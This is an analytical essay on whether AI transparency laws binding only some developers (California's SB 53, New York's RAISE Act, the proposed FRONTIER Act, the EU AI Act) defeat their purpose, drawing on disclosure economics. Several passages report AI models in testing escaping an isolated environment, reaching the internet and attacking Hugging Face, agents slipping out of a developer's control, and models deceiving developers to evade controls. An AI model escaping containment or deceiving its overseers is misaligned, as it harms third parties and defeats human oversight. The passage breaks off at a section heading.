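# Whether transparency rules that bind only some AI developers defeat their informational purpose

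## What disclosure rules are for and why coverage matters

A disclosure rule requires firms to publish information they could otherwise keep private. Governments have long used such rules for food, company accounts and factory pollution. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now passed laws that require developers of advanced AI models to publish information about safety and training. Some developers fall outside these laws because of their size, the computing power they use, the licence they attach to a model or the place where they do business. Others are required to publish but ignore the requirement. The result is partial coverage, meaning that a disclosure rule binds some firms in a market while others remain free to stay silent.

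Suppose an insurance company is choosing between two AI models for its customer service, and the two are similar in price and speed. The developer of model A has published a risk assessment showing that testers got past the model's safeguards in 3% of attempts. The developer of model B has published nothing. Should the insurer prefer A because it knows something about A, or B because the only bad news it has is about A?

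The answer depends on why B's developer has not disclosed a result. It may have run the same test and got 10%, or it may never have run the test. It may be a small company with no duty to report, or it may have that duty and be hoping that nobody checks. The insurer can't tell which of these is true, because it sees no result in any of them.

### What readers do with a report

A disclosure rule's informational purpose is what its makers want readers to be able to do with the published information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI developers should publish more. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, and it takes no position on any particular legislation. It argues that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do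 and how they might cause harm, but share little of what they know. An index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 gave them, on average, 34% for openness about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for what happens once people use the models.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of tobacco and oil companies that the public needs access to what firms know. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming well, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues also conclude that access is not enough, since a firm can publish and still mislead, and they call their approach "trust but verify".

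Their case runs together several uses of a report that need separating, because they differ in how much coverage they require.

Disclosure lets readers compare firms, as the insurer above wants to do in ranking two models. A public, verified record of safety practices should also push developers to compete on safety, since buyers and critics would notice a developer that did less than its rivals. To make a comparison, readers need a report from every firm they are choosing among. The insurer needs only two reports, but even one missing report would spoil a ranking.

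Another use of disclosure is to hold a firm to its own commitments. If a developer writes down that it will not release a model above a certain level of danger without certain safeguards, employees, journalists and regulators can later check whether it kept its word. This matters because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out in their discussion of whistleblowers, a developer that breaks its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. Such checks are possible even if other firms disclose nothing, provided that the developer keeps reporting and its reports are specific enough to check.

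Policymakers use reports as evidence, and which reports they need depends on the question. One credible report is enough to show a government that a danger exists. A government needs a representative sample of developers to learn how common a safety practice is. It needs information about the developers with the worst practices to decide where to send its few inspectors, and those developers are the most likely to be missing from the reports.

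Finally, outsiders use reports to learn about the industry as a whole. Some of this learning comes through spillover, where one firm's disclosure gives readers information about another firm. For example, researchers have shown that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that works on one language model often works on many others, so readers of a frank report about one model also learn about likely weaknesses in others. Averages and totals are harder to estimate, because a reader who wants to know how safe the typical model is needs either all the reports or a good idea of which developers didn't report.

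Only comparison strictly requires every firm to report, and then only the firms being compared. Industry-wide learning is still possible when some firms don't report, if readers understand what is missing. Holding a developer to its commitments hardly depends on whether other firms report.

### Three answers

One view is that partial coverage defeats the purpose of disclosure because it lowers the value of the reports that are published as well as leaving some out. If the silent developers were a random sample of the industry, readers could treat the published reports as a survey with some non-response. But developers choose silence, and those with the worst results have the most reason to choose it. The public record then describes the careful part of the industry, and readers who mistake that part for the whole are falsely reassured. The rule also discourages candour among the developers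 it covers. A developer that has to publish a 3% failure rate may lose customers to one that publishes nothing, which gives it a reason to disclose less in its next report.

An opposing view is that covering the few largest developers is enough. The most dangerous capabilities should appear first in the models that cost the most to train, and only a handful of companies can afford those. Smaller firms often build on the large firms' models and share their weaknesses, so the large firms' reports also inform readers about many smaller firms' models. Compliance costs, meanwhile, fall hardest on small firms. American law similarly singles out banks with at least $250 billion in assets for closer supervision, and exempting smaller institutions is not thought to make bank supervision pointless. The main objection is that covering only the largest developers works well only if size tracks danger.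 Bommasani and colleagues accept the general logic of matching burdens to risks, but they point out that small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small in 2025 by a conventional measure such as head count.

Another view is that coverage is the wrong thing to worry about, because readers learn nothing from uninformative reports even when every developer publishes one. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data and finds three gaps that would remain if every developer in the world complied. First, the required information often does not serve the stated goal. For example, a statement that a data set contains personal information does not help a person check whether a developer used her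 own data. Second, enforcement is weak, because outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model whether the description of its data is true. Third, publication may change nothing, since developers can comply without altering their conduct and most people do not read or understand the large amount of material that disclosure laws produce.

This argument is strongest for training data, which is especially hard to check. It is weaker for risk tests, because an outsider with access to a model can sometimes rerun them. Someone who accepts the argument can also agree that gaps in coverage do damage and still think that a legislator's next hour is better spent on what the reports contain.

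Much of the disagreement is about what readers can infer when a developer discloses nothing. If buyers took nondisclosure as a sign of bad news, exempt developers would publish voluntarily, and gaps in coverage would hardly matter. Economists identified the conditions under which this happens more than forty years ago.

### Unraveling

Suppose five developers run the same safety test and score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and no rule requires them to disclose their results. Each developer knows its own score. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer got which, and they pay each developer in proportion to the score they expect it to have.

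If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average score, 60, from every developer. The developer with 100 loses money as a result, so it publishes. The average of the four silent developers is now 50, so the developer with 80 publishes too. The remaining three have scores of 20, 40 and 60, which average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 remains silent, and buyers can infer its score from its silence.

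This process is called unraveling. Firms disclose voluntarily, starting with the best, because readers take silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that this can happen even with a single seller. In his example, the seller has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer always assumes the worst quality consistent with the statement, so a seller who expects this might as well state the exact number.

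Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The buyer treats the salesman with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom also intends the model to cover regulated firms trying to persuade a regulator.

If AI developers were in this position, it would matter little which of them a disclosure rule covered. A law against lying would be mostly enough, because developers outside the rule would publish anyway and only the worst one would stay silent. But both papers make explicit assumptions about what the buyer knows. Grossman's buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can detect that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer cannot detect this but leaves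 it to others.

### When some silence is innocent

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) model the case in which some firms are silent because they have nothing to disclose. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) uses a simple version in which quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the result is short enough to derive in full.

Let a share p of firms have no information to publish, whatever their true quality. The other firms know their quality and can prove it. Readers know p but cannot tell whether a silent firm has no information or is hiding it, so they value every silent firm at the average quality of the silent group. An informed firm publishes if its quality is above that average, the cut-off t, and stays silent if it is below.

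The silent group then has two parts. Firms with nothing to disclose make up p of the market, and their average quality is 1/2. Informed firms below the cut-off make up (1 − p)t of the market, and their average quality is t/2. The average for the whole group is

[p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t].

A firm exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, which means that this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives

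(1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = (√p − p)/(1 − p) = √p/(1 + √p).

The first form is the one that Franke and Simons give, and the second is the same thing simplified.

With 100 firms and p at 0.25, t is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Twenty-five firms have nothing to disclose and average 0.5. The lowest third of the 75 informed firms, another 25, stay silent and average one sixth. The 50 silent firms together average one third, equal to t. Readers discount silent firms, but they cannot discount them enough to make the bottom third of informed firms disclose, because half of the silent firms have nothing to disclose.

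The surprise is how little innocent silence it takes.

| Firms with nothing to disclose (p) | Informed firms that stay silent | All firms that stay silent | Average quality in published reports (true average 0.50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | none | none | 0.50 |
| 1% | lowest 9% | 10% | 0.55 |
| 4% | lowest 17% | 20% | 0.58 |
| 25% | lowest 33% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 49% | lowest 41% | 70% | 0.71 |

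With one innocent firm in a hundred, 9% of informed firms can already hide. Raising the share of innocent firms from 0% to 1% does more harm than raising it from 25% to 49%. This follows from the square root in the formula. Intuitively, the worst firms gain the most from being mistaken for innocent ones. Innocent firms have an average quality of 0.5, so a firm of quality 0.02 benefits from even a small chance of passing for one.

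This is a small problem for a buyer who wants a good product, because at p = 0.01 about nine firms in ten publish, including all the good ones. It is a much bigger problem for someone who worries about accidents and misuse, because the firms that stay hidden are the worst ones. The last column matters to anyone trying to learn about the industry from its reports. At p = 0.25, a reader who averages the published results gets 0.67, when the true average is 0.50.

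p is the share of developers that have no test results to publish, such as a small company that never ran the tests. It is not the share that the law exempts, because an exempt developer with good results can publish them and, in this model, will. An exemption contributes to p indirectly, because it removes one reason to run tests and gives the developer an honest-sounding explanation for publishing nothing.

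### Exempt developers and non-compliant ones

Some developers are exempt from a disclosure rule because of their size, computing power, licence or location. Others are bound by the rule but do not publish what it requires, which makes them non-compliant. The public record lacks the same information in both cases, but the remedies differ. Exempt developers can be covered only by changing the law, while non-compliance calls for inspection and enforcement.

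Franke and Simons build the distinction into their model, where some firms are legally silent and others illegally so. Their rule binds firms whose value falls below a set line, in the way that accounting standards force out bad news sooner than good. AI laws draw their lines elsewhere, at a coverage threshold such as revenue or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model), so the exact results do not transfer. The reasoning about compliance does. In the basic version, a firm that an enforcer catches must reveal its true value and pay a penalty equal to the amount by which silence had inflated its price. It stands to lose exactly what it stood to gain, so it obeys only if the chance of getting caught is above one half. That chance is smallest for firms just under the line, and even with enforcement at full strength the upper half of the covered range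 stays silent. Franke and Simons also find that raising the chance of detection does more for compliance than raising the penalty. (Stricter enforcement has a cost in their model as well, since it leads some unbound firms to stop disclosing, an effect known as crowding out.)

Readers misjudge silent developers when they cannot tell which ones are exempt. In the earlier example of 100 firms with p = 0.25, suppose that the 25 with nothing to disclose are exempt developers that never ran the tests, while the other 75 have results and a legal duty to publish them, which nobody enforces. If readers cannot tell who is exempt, 25 of the 75 will withhold their results. Readers then value all 50 silent developers at one third, which is too low for the exempt developers, who average one half, and twice the average for those withholding results.

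Suppose the regulator publishes a list of which developers the law binds. Readers can then value the exempt developers at one half and consider the remaining 75 separately. None of those 75 has an innocent reason for silence, so unraveling continues until all but the very worst publish. The number of silent firms halves, even though the law covers the same developers as before and still nobody enforces it. Silence from an exempt developer would remain ambiguous, because that developer may have run the tests and disliked the results.

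Such a list requires someone other than the developer to know who is above the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues warn about thresholds that outsiders cannot check. An earlier New York policy on AI let firms decide for themselves whether the rule applied to them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which hardly any firms reported and nobody could say which ones should have. Outsiders can sometimes reproduce a risk test result, but they would need to monitor the computers to verify training compute, and the size of a training data set may be impossible to observe. A threshold that outsiders cannot check lets a non-compliant developer pass for an exempt one, and the same confusion protects the hiders in the example.

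### What has to hold for AI safety reports

The models above are clean because they assume a good deal. Several of their assumptions look doubtful for AI safety.

Grossman's model assumes that disclosure costs nothing, but a serious risk assessment takes staff and computing time, and some of its contents could help attackers or competitors. Such costs stop unraveling even when every firm has results to publish. Suppose publication costs the equivalent of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. If all firms below t stay silent, readers value them at t/2, so a firm at the cut-off gains t/2 by publishing. That gain covers the cost only when t is at least 0.2, so the lowest fifth of firms stays silent.

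The models also assume that disclosures are true, because buyers can easily check them afterwards. Grossman distinguishes a diamond seller who states a weight from a doctor who claims to be the best in the world. Only the first claim counts as disclosure in his sense, because nobody can verify the second. By that standard, "Testers got past the safeguards in 3% of attempts" is a disclosure, at least if the developer describes the test, but "We take a responsible approach to safety" is not. Claims about training data are harder to classify. They are precise, but Shen and colleagues explain that an AI model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so questioning the model will not reveal everything it was trained on.

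The apple example also has a single scale, since apples are easy to count and every buyer prefers more of them. AI safety covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, privacy and much else, and a model may be better on one and worse on another. Developers also run different tests, and one that tests harder will find more problems and look worse than one with an easy test. Even if everyone agreed on which facts matter, there might be too many to take in. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only k facts out of a larger number and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable ones. Readers who remember only five results from a long safety report may likewise be remembering the five that the developer chose.

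Unraveling also requires readers to know how much the developer knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies cases in which they don't, such as when a listener is unsure how much a witness knew, and finds that unraveling fails there too. AI developers raise a further difficulty because they have some control over what they know. The formula treats p as fixed, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline to run the test and then truthfully say it has nothing to report. If enough developers do this, p rises and everyone else can hide bad results more easily.

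Unraveling also requires readers to assume the worst when information is missing. Whether people do so has to be tested by experiment, and the best-studied cases are diners and shoppers. Buyers must also care about what is being hidden. Grossman's customer cares because he eats the apples he buys, but much of the harm that AI safety reports describe would fall on people who never bought the model. Bommasani and colleagues observe that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. The insurer choosing between A and B may suspect that B's developer is hiding something about cyberattacks, but still buy B because it concludes that the attacks would harm others.

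## American state laws that bind only the largest AI developers

A developer whose customers do not care about harm to third parties has little commercial reason to publish bad test results, so a government that wants them published has to require it and decide which developers to cover. California was the first American state to do so, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Only a few state bills have addressed catastrophic risks from AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 was the first to become law. New York and Illinois have since passed similar bills.

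### Who owes what under SB 53

The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The table follows the text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and the duties in the second column add to those in the first.

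| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model: website, contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the part outside evaluators played, and other steps taken under the framework | No report |
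| No framework | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework on ten listed topics, review it yearly, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | No framework |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | Also send the state confidential summaries of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | May report an incident, as any member of the public may |
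| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make no such statement about following its own framework | No rule in SB 53 |
| Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious danger or violations | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No rule in SB 53 |
| No fine in SB 53 for failing to publish or report | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the Attorney General can bring | No fine |

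This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The public part of the first column contains almost nothing about safety. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example is choosing between two developers that have both trained models above 10^26 operations. The first had revenue of $600 million last year and the second had $400 million. The insurer can read a summary of what the first developer's risk assessments found. The second developer can comply in full without publishing such a summary. Its report will give a web address, a release date and a list of supported languages.

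Neither report has to state the developer's revenue or training compute. The insurer may therefore not know whether the second developer left out its results because it is small or because it is breaking the law. If it published nothing at all, SB 53 would provide no fine. (The act leaves other laws in force, so California's general ban on unlawful business practices might reach it.)

The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earned $300 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 does not count as large until January 2027, even if it released its most capable model in 2026.

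Some of what developers report never reaches the public. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and the act exempts both from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised incident totals. Legislators may learn from it how often incidents occur across the covered companies, but customers won't be able to tell which companies had them.

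### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's SB 53. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that the two laws share a compute threshold, a $500 million revenue threshold and a definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so filings made in 2026 came under California's law alone.

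New York gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Its act exempts universities doing academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The act has no whistleblower protections. Gluck records no duty in either state to hire an independent auditor.

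The most interesting difference for partial coverage is New York's register of developers. Each large frontier developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services giving its identity, owners and contacts, and must renew it every two years. The department publishes a list of those that have filed. As the worked example with 100 firms showed, a public list of who is bound lets readers treat silence from a listed developer as bad news. But the list will omit large developers that fail to file, just as it omits exempt ones. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. A year of daily fines comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company just over the revenue threshold.

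Illinois followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), counts the Illinois and New York frameworks among those that SB 53 inspired. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that they share a broad outline but differ in key definitions and scope.

### How $100 million became $500 million

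An earlier version of SB 53 reached further. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) heard the bill on 11 September 2025, its staff listed how amendments had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The amendments raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits that were due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and made assessments of risk from internal use confidential instead of public.

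The committee's list attributes the changes, including the higher revenue threshold, to the opposition as a whole. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the Legislature amended it, while Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

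Lobbying through trade groups makes it hard to trace a request to one company. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association. This evidence from New York doesn't show that Meta wanted California to set its threshold at $500 million.

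The change in the revenue threshold may also have mattered less than the other changes. It affected only companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million that had already started a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and there were probably few of those. Dropping every model below the compute threshold exempted many more developers, and the removal of audits eliminated the only independent check on what the remaining developers write.

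### The dispute over scope

Supporters of a narrow law argue that it limits compliance costs and targets the most dangerous systems. The California Legislature made both arguments in SB 53's findings, where it says it wants to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, argues that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that Congress should concentrate on a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says small businesses suffer most when states' rules conflict. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports his warning that some services may withdraw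 from states where compliance is too hard.

The cost argument is a good reason to exempt a start-up from writing a framework on ten topics, but it does little to justify asking nothing of that start-up. The basic transparency report would fit on one page, and adding a line saying "we ran no test for catastrophic risk" would cost nothing. Schruers also objects to rules that differ, but a single rule covering many developers would address that complaint as well as a single rule covering few.

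The best-known objection that such laws may overlook dangerous models came from Governor Newsom. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which is open to the same objection. The Legislature partly concedes the point in the law's findings, stating that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

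Defenders can reply that the law requires a yearly review of its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department can only recommend changes, and making them now takes a new act. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the amendments of 2025 removed that power.

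In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, calls SB 53, the narrower law, a mistake.

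The statute's definitions help explain why. An incident counts as critical if it involves death or bodily injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. It also counts if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. The attack does not clearly fit any of these descriptions, though it arguably fits the last. The duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer makes a model available to others, so it does not apply to a model still in testing.

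The law clearly covered OpenAI, so covering more companies would not have helped here. In August, OpenAI itself proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Wiener's complaint and Newsom's earlier one would require different amendments, though both are often called objections to a narrow law.

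### How much computing 10^26 operations is

The compute line decides who is covered at all, and a rule of thumb gives a fair idea of where a model stands:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that a model learns from. Many models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any given token. For each token, training requires about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) on the forward pass through the model, and about four more on the backward pass to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

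Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters. If Mistral trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the total is

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 9 × 10^24.

That amount of training compute is less than a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26 operations and slightly below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A model of this size would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, a developer would need a model with about 560 billion active parameters to reach it.

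California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which a developer trains a model on examples or on the results of its own attempts. These stages would hardly matter for this model, because Mistral would have to put some 230 trillion tokens through reinforcement learning to cover the remaining 9.1 × 10^25 operations. That figure assumes about eight operations per active parameter per token, two to generate an attempt and six to learn from it. The later stages can matter more for a developer closer to the threshold. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on its first training run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has crossed the threshold, though people outside the company probably won't know it.

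SB 53 may not count some other computing that contributes to a model. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, and the law does not mention the operations that went into the larger model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not covered either, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

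Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the frontier by about four months. The estimate and the arithmetic may concern different models, since the best open model may have used far more computing than Mistral Large 4. Even so, together they cast doubt on the idea that danger begins at 10^26 operations. If the gap is four months, a capability that worries a large developer in its January report may be available by May in an open model whose developer may not have to publish a report.

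Readers can learn something useful about the May model's capabilities from the January report, but much less about its safeguards, because the first developer can block dangerous requests on its own servers, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its protections.

### Which developers are in

No public register of training compute exists, so any list of covered developers is partly guesswork. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that a draft federal bill with the same revenue threshold would cover. Meta's revenue is far above the threshold, so it very probably belongs on the list too.

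| Position under SB 53 | Developers | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probably large frontier developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta | Revenue over $500 million and very large training runs |
| Unknown | Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA | Revenue far over the line; computing spent on their own models unclear |
| Unknown | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Computing unclear; California would find it hard to enforce the law in China |
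| Unknown, perhaps out | Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42 | Smaller AI developers whose computing is unclear |
| Probably out | Mistral | About 9 × 10^24 operations, if Large 4 is its largest run and the assumed token count is right |

Being abroad does not exempt a developer. Gluck points out that SB 53 does not restrict itself to companies based in California.

For many companies in the middle of the table, readers cannot tell whether the law applies. They cannot tell, for example, whether DeepSeek breaks the law when it publishes no frontier AI framework. Yet several companies of uncertain status do publish safety policies. Voluntary disclosure was substantial but incomplete before SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, including Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver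 and G42, but not Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Twenty companies had promised to publish one.

### The first year of filings

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the company as the first major developer to do so. The framework explains how Anthropic evaluates risks from cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the other four developers most likely to be covered (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had also published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as American and European deadlines approached.

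These documents are harder to compare. SB 53 lists ten topics, so a reader can find each developer's approach to outside evaluation, for example. But the Assembly committee said that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires any specific test. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. One developer could define an unacceptable risk as a score on a test and another as the judgement of its own experts, and both would comply. The insurer can therefore check whether each developer addresses cyberattacks but can't rank the developers.

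The frameworks should work better for holding a developer to its commitments. A large developer has to follow its own framework and can be fined if it does not. It also has to explain any material change within 30 days.

The fines also give developers a reason to promise less, since the state can fine them for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that it can revise as it likes. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to reverse changes it made in version 3.0 of that policy. The fines will protect the least important commitments if developers put their firmest ones in voluntary policies and their vaguest in compliance frameworks.

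The main court case of 2026 rested on other California law rather than SB 53's own penalties. At the start of October, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded information from OpenAI and was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safe its testing was. No court has ruled on the allegations.

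The Unfair Competition Law has no compute threshold, so in principle it applies to a small developer that makes a misleading safety claim as much as to OpenAI, but it does not help against a developer that makes no claims.

International Business Times UK reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 occasions on which agents in testing slipped out of the company's control. The figure calls for caution because a developer that monitors its agents less closely would have a lower count. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Other developers now know that a count like this can end up in a complaint against them.

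Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for further legislation. Varona (2026) says in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that they include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, which would go well beyond disclosure.

### What Congress might do to the state laws

As of early December 2026, no act of Congress overrides SB 53 or similar state laws. The Trump administration has tried other ways to preempt them, that is, to displace them with federal law. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, and the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes its view that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". In July the Federal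 Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat some state laws as preempted. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

The proposal that matters most for disclosure began as a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft kept the $500 million threshold, added independent audits every six months and barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In July, Obernolte and Trahan put the draft's safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

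That bill has three tiers. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece from September 2026, large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Only very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their frameworks are good enough. The piece accepts the tiers but warns that a shortage of assessors could hold up a new company until its money runs out.

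The audits would make the largest developers' reports more credible, but the preemption clause could keep smaller developers exempt from state disclosure rules. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A state that found an exempt developer's model dangerous could not extend its disclosure rule to that developer.

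Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under that version, a state could presumably still cover smaller developers. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the panel Keith covered that he objects to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." He plans to bring back his own bill on safety protocols and incident reports next session.

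## The European Union's broader duty and its uneven observance

The European Union's AI Act covers far more developers than the American state laws do. Its basic duties apply to every developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market (a "provider" in the Act's terms), however small its revenue.

SmolLM3, a small open-weight model from Hugging Face, gives an idea of the reach. According to Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, it has 3 billion parameters, and Hugging Face reports training it on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The rule of thumb applied earlier to Mistral Large 4 gives, for 10 trillion tokens,

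6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23,

which is less than one five-hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 starts. Hugging Face has nonetheless published a summary of the training data on the European form.

### What developers must write, and who can read it

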